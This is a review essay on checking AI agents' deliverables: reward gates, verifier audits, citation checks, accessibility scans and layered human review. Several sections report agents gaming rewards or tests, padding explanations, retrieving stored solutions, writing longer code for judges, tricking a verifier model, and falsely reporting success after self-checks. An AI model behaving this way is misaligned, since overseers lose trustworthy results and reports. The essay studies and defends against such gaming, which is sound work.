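An all-or-nothing gate can still work if enough attempts pass it. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave zero reward to any web page that failed to produce valid screenshots, and otherwise used a language model's visual score. About 40% of pages rendered at the start of training and about 80% at the end. With eight attempts per request, all eight would fail less than 2% of the time if each had a 40% chance of rendering, but about two-thirds of the time if each had a 5% chance.

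A weighted sum invites a different shortcut, because a high score on an easy part can make up for a low score on a hard one. Suppose half the reward came from *Q* and half from the absence of label faults:

| Form | Weighted sum | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty, no label faults | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Rated 0.8, all the label faults | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Rated 0.8, no label faults | 0.90 | 0.84 |

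Under the sum, the nearly empty form scores higher than a useful one with bad labels. Under the published formula, it scores lower than any working form because it fails a gate. Even if it passed, a *Q* of zero would leave it with a score of only 0.20.

Gates encourage work that barely passes them. The page counts as nearly empty if the browser's text outline of it has fewer than 400 characters, so filler text would be enough to pass that check. The gain would be small here because the reward on the next line is so low without a good *Q*. A multiplier has a different weakness. Removing all the label faults adds 0.40 to the reward of a perfect form but only 0.08 to that of a form rated 0.2, so a model that writes poor forms has little incentive to fix its labels until the rest improves.

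The study tested the trained agent by having a simulated user operate each form, a check that the reward never included. A task succeeded only if the database ended in exactly the right state. Success rose from 27.7% before reinforcement learning to 36.0% after it. The test was not wholly independent of the reward's design, because a language model had twice revised the reward formula by comparing rewards with database results from sample tasks. The revisions also changed several parts of the formula together, and the published results can't show how much the accessibility multiplier contributed. The multiplier may well have helped, because the simulated user finds controls by the same names that a screen reader would announce, but no disabled people used the forms in the study.

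Penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. Li and colleagues first penalised revisions that made a page worse, and the model learned to revise less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that discards any revision that doesn't improve the score. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, five people preferred the trained model's page in 50 cases and the original model's in 20, with 30 ties. The reward did not include human preference, so this too is evidence that training on an imperfect score can improve the work itself.

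### Filtering tasks and monitoring the agent

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, lists three qualities a verifier needs. Scalability means being cheap enough to use throughout training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention the verdict reflects, and robustness is whether the verdict stays reliable as a stronger model searches for weaknesses. The team argues that common verifiers usually have only two of the three. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Language models used as judges are scalable and more faithful but easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow and costly to judge millions of attempts.

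The team first tried to make tests more faithful by removing bad training tasks. An AI agent inspected each project and judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the model could not read, and some tests required the original author's typing errors. Judging the match was harder than judging clarity. The best version of the filter had 76% precision and 87% recall on the match, compared with 100% and 83% on clarity. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

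Filtering does not stop an agent from using a shortcut to pass a good test. The team reviewed its agent's attempts during training and found that most kinds of suspicious behaviour did not come with a higher pass rate. Attempts that tailored the code to the visible tests, for example, passed less often than average. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution were the main exception. They made up only 4.3% of the total but passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would tend to reinforce them.

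The team therefore added a monitor that examines the agent's commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward when it finds a known shortcut. Another AI agent regularly reviews new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor doesn't yet cover. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of all attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
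| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points with the monitor. Anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although more than 40% of its passes involved a shortcut. Much of the gain in clean passes may come from tasks that the agent could already solve without a shortcut but had learned to solve with one.

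In its introduction, the team credits the improvement to the filter and the monitor together, but it compared training with and without the monitor. The definition of a clean pass also depends on the monitor, so a model that had learned a shortcut outside the monitor's list would count as clean, much as a page with useless image descriptions counts as accessible under A11yn's reward. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but a check by people who had no part in designing the monitor would be stronger evidence.

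Language-model judges need similar maintenance. When the Qwen Team rewarded web pages based on screenshots and source code, the model learned to raise its scores by writing ever longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this and led to better test results. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that use simulated phone apps, reports that an agent in training learned to get false passes from the verifier's language model. The team stopped this by adding another check.

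### Training against verifiers with known errors

In most of these studies, nobody knows the true quality of each attempt, so it is hard to say how much harm a flawed reward does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed so that a program can calculate that quality exactly. A small language model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to settle the decision. An explanation's true score is high if it cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

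The researchers then trained the same model against weakened versions of this verifier, while using the exact verifier to record the true score. The table gives both results for any version they ran twice.

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
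| Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Misjudges each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misjudges each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated set of access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

Training against the second verifier in the table made the explanations worse than they were before training. In the first of its two runs, the verifier's score was 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough. An automatic check that every claim has at least one supporting source would have the same weakness, since adding ten irrelevant sources to the supporting one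 would not change the result.

GRPO trains the model on differences between the scores in a group of attempts. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the model almost always stated the right decision. The attempts in a group therefore usually all received full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The outdated rules often gave wrong scores but did little harm, because they still ranked most explanations correctly. A verifier that is too strict or too lenient by the same amount on every attempt doesn't affect what the model learns.

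Random errors did more damage here than in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where a model tolerated high error rates. The rates are not directly comparable, because with a 15% chance of misjudging each of ten features, about 80% of explanations have at least one feature misjudged.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier gave the worse of two sample explanations the higher score, counting a tie as half an error. The rate was 21% for the verifier that led to padding and 50%, the same as chance, for the one that checked only the decision. They recommend this audit before any training run, along with a check of whether the verifier tends to score too high or too low. In their experiments, verifiers that scored too high did more harm than others with the same rate of ranking errors. The same audit would be easy to run on a linter or an accessibility checker,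 given pairs of deliverables that people had already ranked.

In ten further runs with different models and software, the padded explanations always scored below those from training on the exact verifier, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. The difference was statistically clear in seven runs. All the models were small, and the task is narrower than writing a report or a website.

The model trained to pad also kept doing so outside its training task. When it explained decisions under real access rules it had never seen, it still cited nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest of all the trained versions. But few of the features in these rules were irrelevant, so citing everything added few irrelevant citations, and the model had the highest combined score for precision and recall.

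## Observations from published papers, public websites and software projects

In the experiment on padded explanations, a program could calculate the true quality of every answer. Nobody has such a score for a published paper, a public website or a code change in everyday use, so researchers look for faults that leave a visible trace, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. They also mostly see work that somebody has already accepted.

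### Fabricated references in conference papers

Three to five experts reviewed each of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of them, and its staff then reviewed the references that the checker could not trace. GPTZero reported 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

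In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 fabricated citations by type. Sixty-six were wholly invented, 27 mixed real and false details, and four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Two contained unfinished template text, including an author named "Firstname Lastname", which anyone reading the reference list could have noticed.

Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined several kinds of fault, and argues that this helped them get past reviewers. But the method gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, so this result was almost inevitable. The counts also don't show how the references arose. Of the 53 papers, 49 contained one or two fabrications. Ansari takes this as a sign of light AI use, but an author could equally have used AI heavily and corrected most of its mistakes.

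*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) shows how many false alarms an automated search for fabricated references can produce. The researchers extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers at three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Their program focused on references to papers from these conferences or from a large preprint archive, and flagged a reference if no title in its databases was at least 90% similar to the cited one. This left 2,950 papers with at least one flagged reference, and the researchers confirmed a fabrication in 295 of them by hand.

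| Suspicious references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A conference that rejected every flagged paper would therefore turn away nine papers without a confirmed fabrication for each paper with one. If it rejected only papers with four or more suspicious references, about three-quarters of its rejections would be correct, but it would catch 59 of the 295 affected papers (20%).

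The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.3%) to 275 in 2025 (2.6%). A noisier search cannot explain much of the rise, because the share of papers with only false alarms barely changed, from 14.0% to 15.5%. The true numbers are probably higher, since the program examined only some references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched 113,588 references in computing-education papers published since 2021 for fabricated ones. They confirmed 30 of 464 candidates, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, one of the field's main conferences, fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The number of affected papers rose only from three to seven, because several contained more than one. That increase is small enough that it could be chance, but it agrees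 with the much larger rise at the language-processing conferences.

Reviewers missed faults that a simple lookup would have caught, particularly wholly invented works. But people also had to check the lookups' results. Inspection confirmed only 10% of the papers flagged by Sakai and colleagues' program and 6% of Denny and colleagues' candidates, and the re-audit of 50 survey papers showed how inaccurate a count can be without that step. Denny and colleagues also examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data were wrong.

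Reviewers may catch more bad references than the published papers suggest. In the two submission rounds tied to ACL and EMNLP 2025, 30% and 24% of the papers released as preprints contained a suspicious reference, compared with about 18% of the papers published at those conferences. Sakai and colleagues think peer review filtered out some of these papers. The evidence is weak because most suspicious references are false alarms and only about one submission in six was public. Reviewers may also have rejected the papers for other reasons.

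### What a scan of a million home pages can establish

The largest source of field data on websites is an automated checker, WAVE. Each year WebAIM, the organisation behind it, scans the home pages of the million most popular sites. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) dates the latest scan to February 2026. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) reports that WAVE detected an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. Ott's *this still not for everyone* reports that the share of pages with at least one detected WCAG failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, still below the 97.8% of 2019.

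Whether web accessibility got worse depends partly on whether errors are counted per page or per element. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* notes that the average page grew by 22.5%, to 1,437 elements. Errors per page rose, but errors per hundred elements fell from about 4.3 to 3.9, so developers may have become slightly more careful with each element.

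The scan gives good evidence that most home pages fail WCAG. It wrongly counts a page as failing only if every error that WAVE reports there is a false alarm, which is unlikely on a page with dozens of reported errors. The scan shows much less about the other 4% of pages. WebAIM (2019) stated that its first survey covers only issues that a program can detect. Automated tools missed most of the failures that Roselli found by hand. A scan of home pages also can't reveal that a shop's checkout is unusable.

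Six kinds of failure account for 96% of those detected, and Ott notes that they have been the same six since the survey began. If site owners had agents clear these six before publication, the share of pages with no detected failure could rise from 4% to a large majority within a year or two. Some of that would be real progress, but WAVE would still miss useless labels and keyboard faults. Few owners can yet be using a clean WAVE report as an acceptance check, because nearly all the pages would fail it.

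The survey also doesn't record how people made the pages. It can't show whether AI-written code contributed to the rise in 2026.

### The order against accessiBe

Some companies have sold automation to make websites meet accessibility standards, as well as to check them. accessiBe said its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website WCAG-compliant. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year".

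In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint that called such claims false, misleading or unsubstantiated. In the passage Fredrikson quotes, the FTC alleged that the plug-in had in a number of instances failed to make menus, headings, tables, images and recordings accessible. The FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

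The FTC's case summary, *accessiBe Inc*, dates the final order to April 2025. The FTC required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant or keep it compliant.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations, and the phrase "a number of instances" does not give a failure rate. The order still allows accessiBe to sell the plug-in. It matters to buyers because it requires the company to be able to support a claim of conformance, and a clean automated scan would be poor support for one.

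### Loosened types and deleted tests

Software projects keep much more detailed records than websites do. A public project usually stores every accepted change, line by line, so researchers can look for signs that agents pass checks by weakening them.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares how often agents and people add `any` in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with a type checker. Marking a value as `any` turns off type checking for the ways the program uses it. Across 545 agent-written changes and 269 human ones, all involving types, agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per change, and people 0.24 times.

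That difference is ninefold but small relative to the variation between changes (Cohen's *d* = 0.32). This implies a standard deviation of about six uses per change, so a minority of changes with very many uses probably produced much of the average. The comparison is also per change, not per line, so agents would add more `any` simply by making larger changes. Results varied by agent, and GitHub Copilot removed more uses than it added.

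Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' changes and rejected 42.6%, while they accepted 25.3% of the human changes and rejected 2.6%. The agents' higher acceptance rate surprised the researchers, who suggest that reviewers may be letting type problems through. However, if the acceptance and rejection figures cover the same changes, projects had not yet decided on about 72% of the human ones. Of the changes they had decided on, they accepted 91% of the human ones and 52% of the agents'.

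Comparisons that combine many projects have another weakness, because projects differ both in their habits and in how much they use agents. Suppose researchers count how many changes touch the tests in two projects:

| Changes that touch tests | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Project with many tests | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Project with few tests | 60 of 200 (30%) | 168 of 400 (42%) |
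| Both projects together | 760 of 1,200 (63%) | 248 of 500 (50%) |

Agents touch tests more often within each project but less often overall, because most of their changes are in the project with few tests. A similar effect could distort Lee and colleagues' figures in either direction.

In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 merged changes in 391 Java projects, including 18,375 that agents had helped to write. Across all projects, 60.1% of agent-supported changes and 59.4% of human ones touched test code. When the researchers compared changes within the same project and allowed for their size, the odds of touching test code were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported changes. In a project where half of the human changes touch tests, about 62% of agent-supported changes of similar size would do so.

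In a study that included only merged changes, the odds that an agent-supported change deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times those for a human change, depending on the kind of work. This is evidence against the idea that agents often get changes accepted by deleting inconvenient tests. It isn't conclusive, because the data would not show a deletion if a reviewer rejected the change over it or restored the test before merging.

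Agent-supported changes also modified existing tests less often than human changes did, with odds 0.70 to 0.76 times as high. This could be a weakness, because Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. An agent that responds to failures gets no indication that such a test needs updating.

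New tests can be weak in other ways. Some use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, such as a fake payment service that always reports success. Programmers use mocks for good reasons, but a mocked test can pass even if the real component behaves differently. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, among commits (saved sets of edits) involving tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of others. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which analysed more than 200,000 files, found that agents and people wrote similar proportions of strong and weak assertions, the lines in a test that state the expected result. But agents' tests were more likely to be flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on unchanged code.

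### What happens after a change is accepted

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. If agents often passed checks superficially, one would expect their rate to be higher than the human one. However, people may give agents easier tasks, and a project reverts a change only after somebody notices a serious enough problem, so an unused library part or a loosened type could stay in place for years.

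*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined agents' merged bug fixes with a static analyser and found many issues, such as duplicated text and overly complex code. The number of issues depended largely on how much code the agent had changed, so agents with more issues were not necessarily writing worse code. The study concludes that a merge alone is not enough to show quality.

Code is often merged with no record that a person reviewed it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review for 71% of agent-written changes, but AI tools did 58% of those reviews without a person, so only about 30% of the changes had a recorded human review. By the same calculation, at most a third of human-written changes in the same projects had one. The real shares are probably higher, because maintainers may read code without leaving a comment.

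### Agent releases that passed every check

Developers of coding agents use automated checks to decide whether each new version is fit to release. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. They kept the language model the same and changed only the surrounding program, which supplies the instructions, runs the tools and manages the conversation. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

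The share of tasks solved showed no significant trend, but the agent's use of tokens, the pieces of text in which providers usually measure and bill a model's work, rose sharply. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest about 668,000. Two updates stand out:

| Update | Tokens per task before | Tokens per task after | Increase | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
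| 0.1.4 to 0.1.5 | 217,000 | 330,000 | 52% | 26% before and after |
| 0.2.3 to 0.3.0 | 259,000 | 600,000 | 131% | 26% before, 33% after |

Every code change in both updates had passed the project's automated checks. The second update may have helped, but a gain of seven successes in 100 attempts could easily be chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the first increase mainly to rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. Because they compared whole releases, they could not measure how much each change contributed.

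Nothing here suggests that anybody gamed the checks. The tests examined whether the program worked correctly, but not how much the agent spent on a task. Measuring spending requires running the agent on real tasks, which costs far more than running an ordinary test. The developers could run a small fixed set of tasks before each release and block the release if spending shows a large unexplained increase. Ten tasks would probably have been enough to show that spending had doubled, although small increases would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

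The researchers reran old releases under controlled conditions, which let them separate the program's effect from the model's. Users who saw only that their bills had risen had no way to tell the two effects apart, and many blamed the model.

### Why the cause is usually unclear

Suppose an auditor finds a comment in the transport office's chart script that switches off a linter warning. The finished script looks the same whether the agent hid a real fault to pass the check, copied the comment from a similar file without thinking, or suppressed a false warning.

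Developers often suppress static analysis warnings in ordinary software. *Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects, about one for every six files if evenly spread. Many of the suppressed warnings concerned conventions, including 639 suppressions of a warning about names. These figures give only a baseline. To show that agents suppress more warnings than people do, researchers would need to count suppressions by both in the same projects, and to show gaming they would also need to know which warnings were right.

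*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied public collections of rules for detecting security threats, where maintainers add exceptions to stop a rule from flagging certain events. Of 1,203 exceptions matched to a commit message (the note a programmer writes when saving a change), 30.9% had messages suggesting a reason such as a false alarm, compared with 3.0% of other revisions. The true share prompted by false alarms is probably higher, because most messages are very short. Messages that don't suggest a reason don't show whether the exception was justified.

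Fabricated references also have mixed origins. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, and more than one published paper cites it. An author could have copied that entry in good faith, and a citation checker that relied on the same index would confirm it. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Neither false reference shows that the author who cited it used AI or tried to deceive a checker.

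It can also be hard to tell whether an agent or a person wrote the code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of agents' code after merging, identifies agents by the traces they leave in project records. Code that a person pasted from a chatbot leaves no such trace, so it counts as human. This tends to make the measured difference between the two groups smaller than the real one.

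A log of the agent's work can resolve much of this uncertainty. In an experiment with coding agents, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 work steps for signs of tampering with tests. Agents edited test files in 445 of them. The tasks had asked for new tests, but the same edits might look suspicious in a public project. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version passed its own tests while failing the original ones. If the steps were independent, the true rate of either behaviour on these tasks is unlikely to be above about 0.6%.

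Public projects usually contain the finished change but not the log of the agent's work. With the log, an auditor could see whether the agent received a warning, tried to fix the cause and then switched the warning off. Somebody would still have to read the code to decide whether the warning was right.

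## Combining validators with human review

Reading an agent's log and code takes time, and few teams can do it for every deliverable. Teams can save reviewers' time by running the easiest checks first. Validators with precise rules belong at the start because they take seconds and seldom reject sound work. Held-out checks follow because they are harder to build and lose much of their value if the agent learns what they contain. People review the work last, judging whether it serves its purpose and whether its content is right.

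For the cycling report, the schema validator, the linter and the citation lookup would run first. A held-out check could then run the chart script on a new data file or compare a few rider counts with the stations' logs, which might catch the wrong count of 1,420. A person would read the image descriptions and open the paper on injuries.

A validator that raises many false alarms, like the static analysers that flagged most of the secure programs in one test, doesn't belong in the first stage, but reviewers can still use its warnings to decide where to look.

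### What each layer leaves behind

Suppose 300 of 1,000 deliverables are defective, the validators catch 180 of them, and neither validators nor reviewers reject sound work. The other 120 defective deliverables pass along with the 700 sound ones, so 820 reach the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers catch 70% of the defective deliverables they read.

| What the reviewers read | Deliverables read | Defective ones caught | Defective ones left | Escape rate |
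|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 120 | 14.6% |
| Everything | 820 | 84 | 36 | 4.9% |
| A random fifth | 164 | 17 | 103 | 12.8% |
| A chosen fifth that holds 60% of the defective ones | 164 | 50 | 70 | 9.0% |
| Everything, but catching only 35% | 820 | 42 | 78 | 10.0% |

A random fifth contains about 24 of the 120 defective deliverables, so reviewers catch about one for every ten deliverables they read. The chosen fifth contains 72, so they catch about one for every three.

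The last row describes reviewers who share the validators' blind spots, for example because they check only that every image has a description. They read all 820 deliverables and still leave more defective ones undetected than better reviewers who read a well-chosen fifth. A team with little reviewing time therefore gains more by telling reviewers what the validators can't check than by asking them to read more.

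The table assumes that the 180 rejected deliverables are never resubmitted. If agents revise and resubmit all of them until they pass, and 60 are still defective, then 180 defective deliverables reach the reviewers in total, and 54 of these remain after the reviewers read everything.

The assumption that a fifth of the work can hold 60% of the defects has some experimental support. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker rate 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The checker searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the most common one. The researchers gave people the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower.

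The checker was right about 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of those 280, so about 47% of its errors were in 15% of the sentences. This is roughly the concentration the table assumes. People's majority vote was right on 71.3% of the 280, and using those votes raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The other 53% or so of the checker's errors were in sentences it was confident about, which no person would see under this arrangement.

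### Checks that the requested feature still works

A gate should confirm that the requested feature still exists. The deletion check in *Fixed or Deleted?* nearly stopped agents from removing new files, but a test that uses the feature is stronger because it also covers removals within a file.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) builds such tests into a benchmark of 69 programming projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, and in each step the agent extends or changes its own earlier code. Most verifiers test earlier features as well as the new requirements, so an agent that breaks an earlier feature usually gets no credit for the step. When the task is to make a library faster, the agent gets credit only if the outputs are still correct and the speed passes a threshold. When the task is to move a program to newer components, the verifier checks that the old ones are gone, because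 an agent could otherwise just switch off the warnings about them.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Zeng and colleagues did not compare verifiers with and without the retests, so the benchmark doesn't show how many superficial passes the retests prevent.

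### Private tests on fresh inputs

A held-out check works best if its inputs are new as well as hidden. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up 32 scientific programs without changing the required computation. For up to eight hours, an agent could run a public test on about two inputs to see whether its program was correct and how fast it ran. A separate verifier then rebuilt the program from the submitted files and ran it on about four private inputs. For a simulation of air flowing over a wing, these included other wind speeds and wing angles. Some tasks generated new random inputs for every evaluation.

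Rebuilding the program ensures that the verifier tests the code the agent delivered, and fresh inputs make stored answers useless. The verifier accepted 472 of 512 submissions as correct. The 40 failures include crashes and timeouts, so they are not a count of attempts to game the public test.

The transport office could similarly test the chart script on a second file of rider counts, with different years and totals. A script that contains fixed numbers, or always plots 2023, would pass on the original file but fail on the second. Testing on more files would not reveal that a chart is hard to read.

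### Trying the gate on known-bad work

A team can test its gate by submitting work it knows is bad. Liu and colleagues did this for two of their tasks with 14 prepared programs, six valid and eight invalid. The verifier accepted all the valid programs and rejected each invalid one for the fault it contained. Four of the invalid programs had passed tests of a single component and failed only when the verifier ran the whole application.

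Eight rejections are encouraging but don't establish a low error rate. A gate that wrongly accepted 31% of such programs would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting eight in a row. Prepared faults also cover only what the designers thought of.

Zeng and colleagues searched more actively for weaknesses by trying to pass their own verifiers without doing the work. Several attempts succeeded against early versions. In one, a program that reused stored results appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the genuine reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs every time it measures the speed. Experienced engineers also reviewed each task twice, the second time asking whether anyone could pass the verifier without completing the work.

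A team with hundreds of validators may have to test only a sample. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes 823 generated checks of whether coding agents follow software projects' policies. Two people independently audited 150 of them. The sample included every check from projects with ten or fewer and at least five from each of the others, because a simple random sample could have missed the projects with few checks.

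The office already has a suitable bad submission, the original cycling report. If the revised gate still accepts it, the office knows that the revision didn't address at least one of its three faults.

### Claims linked to the passages that support them

In a long report, finding the evidence for a claim can take longer than judging it. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that research agents should link each important claim to the specific passage behind it. They propose measuring provenance coverage (how many claims have such links), provenance soundness (whether the linked passages support the claims), how openly the report shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes.

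A program can easily check coverage, but an agent can pass that check superficially by linking every claim to some passage. A program can also confirm that the quoted passage appears in the source, which would expose invented quotations. A reviewer has to judge soundness, but the link makes this much faster. In the cycling report, a reviewer would see a sentence about ridership next to a passage about injuries and notice the mismatch without reading the whole paper. Because the agent chooses the passage, though, the reviewer may need to read the surrounding text to tell whether the extract is misleading.

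Rasheed and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally, but Jain and colleagues tested a related idea by giving people different kinds of help from the AI fact-checker. Showing people only search results and quoted evidence made them more accurate on the sentences where the checker had low confidence. With this help, the combined accuracy of people and checker reached 91.3%. When people also saw the checker's verdict and confidence, they relied on the checker too much. The links should therefore show the evidence without an automatic "supported" label.

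As people became more practised, the quoted evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A team that adopts claim links would have to keep measuring whether the links help its reviewers.

### Random audits of accepted work

Choosing the riskiest work for review finds more defects, but it can't show how many remain in the rest. If the office sends only long reports to reviewers, it learns nothing about defects in short ones. It also needs to review a random sample of everything it accepts.

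Suppose auditors examine *n* randomly chosen deliverables and find no defects. If the escape rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest escape rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If auditors find no defects in 100 random audits, the escape rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 1% requires about 300 audits with no defects. If the auditors find one defect in 100, the bound rises to about 4.7%.

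The rule assumes that auditors notice every defect. If they notice 70%, the escape rate could still be up to about 4.2% after 100 audits with no findings. If they share the validators' blind spots and notice only 35%, the rate could be as high as 8.4%.

Audits reveal a poor gate much sooner. In the example above, 14.6% of the deliverables that pass the validators are defective. Auditors who notice 70% of defects would have a 96% chance of finding at least one in 30 audits. A team that has never audited its accepted work could learn a lot by spending an afternoon checking 30 deliverables.

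An audit result applies only to work like that in the sample, so a new model or a new kind of task needs new audits. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials that experts had checked for a university course, warns that people might keep labelling material "verified" after they stop checking it carefully, if the volume of material grows faster than the time available to check it. The study recommends recording who checked what, and when.

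### How the UK monitors public-sector websites

The UK government combines several of these layers, although it monitors websites in general rather than agents' work. Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring* describes a simplified test and a detailed one. In the simplified test, an auditor runs the checker Axe on a small selection of pages and confirms its severe and critical findings by hand. The auditor then moves through each page with the keyboard, enlarges it to 400%, looks for video and moving content, and reads the site's accessibility statement. In the detailed test, auditors check every applicable WCAG criterion on a wider range of pages and also use assistive technology. Where possible, they follow at least one service from start to finish.

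The results are in Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024), which covers January 2022 to September 2024:

| | Simplified test | Detailed test |
|---|---|---|
| Websites tested | 1,151 | 52 |
| Websites with no issues found | 10 | 0 |
| Average issues found per website | 23 | 53 |
| Issues fixed during monitoring | 53% | 68% |

The detailed test found more issues partly because it covers more pages and mostly larger organisations. The figures still suggest that a clean result on a simplified test would prove little, and GDS tells organisations that simplified tests miss some errors.

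About 43% of the issues in the simplified tests concerned keyboard use, the visibility and order of keyboard focus, or text and layout at high zoom. The auditors look for all of these with short manual checks because a scan is unlikely to find them. In Mishra and colleagues' sample, axe-core found none of the ten keyboard problems. A few minutes of testing with the Tab key can therefore add much more than a second scan with similar rules.

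After each test, the organisation receives a report and normally has 12 weeks to make repairs. Auditors then recheck only the issues they reported, so they could miss damage that a repair caused elsewhere on the site. By then, only 303 of the websites in the simplified tests had fixed everything or had a short-term plan to do so, but further correspondence raised the number to 640. If an organisation doesn't respond or leaves too much unfixed, GDS can recommend that an equality regulator consider enforcement.

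GDS also retested a random sample of sites from the previous monitoring period. Of the 47 with comparable results, 23 had originally needed no further action. Six of those 23 now needed a regulator's attention, while six other sites had improved enough to need none. Changes in the test method and website redesigns explain some of this movement, but an earlier pass was still a poor guide to a site's current condition.

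### The argument for ending human code review

A government team can test about a thousand websites in under three years, but a busy software company may accept that many code changes in a week. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people can't keep up and that agents should take over most reviewing. As agents write more code, either the review queue grows or reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass, in which case the company pays for human review but gets little assurance from it.

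Monperrus adds that developers in large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes more cheaply. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which somebody must be legally responsible. They would also step in when an agent reported uncertainty.

The essay contains no new data, and some of its evidence is weaker than it seems. It cites agents' high SWE-bench scores as evidence of their ability, although METR's maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed. It also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although the same model can produce different verdicts on the same code. The argument about volume doesn't depend on either point, and the first table supports it. In that table, full reading leaves the fewest defects but requires 820 reviews.

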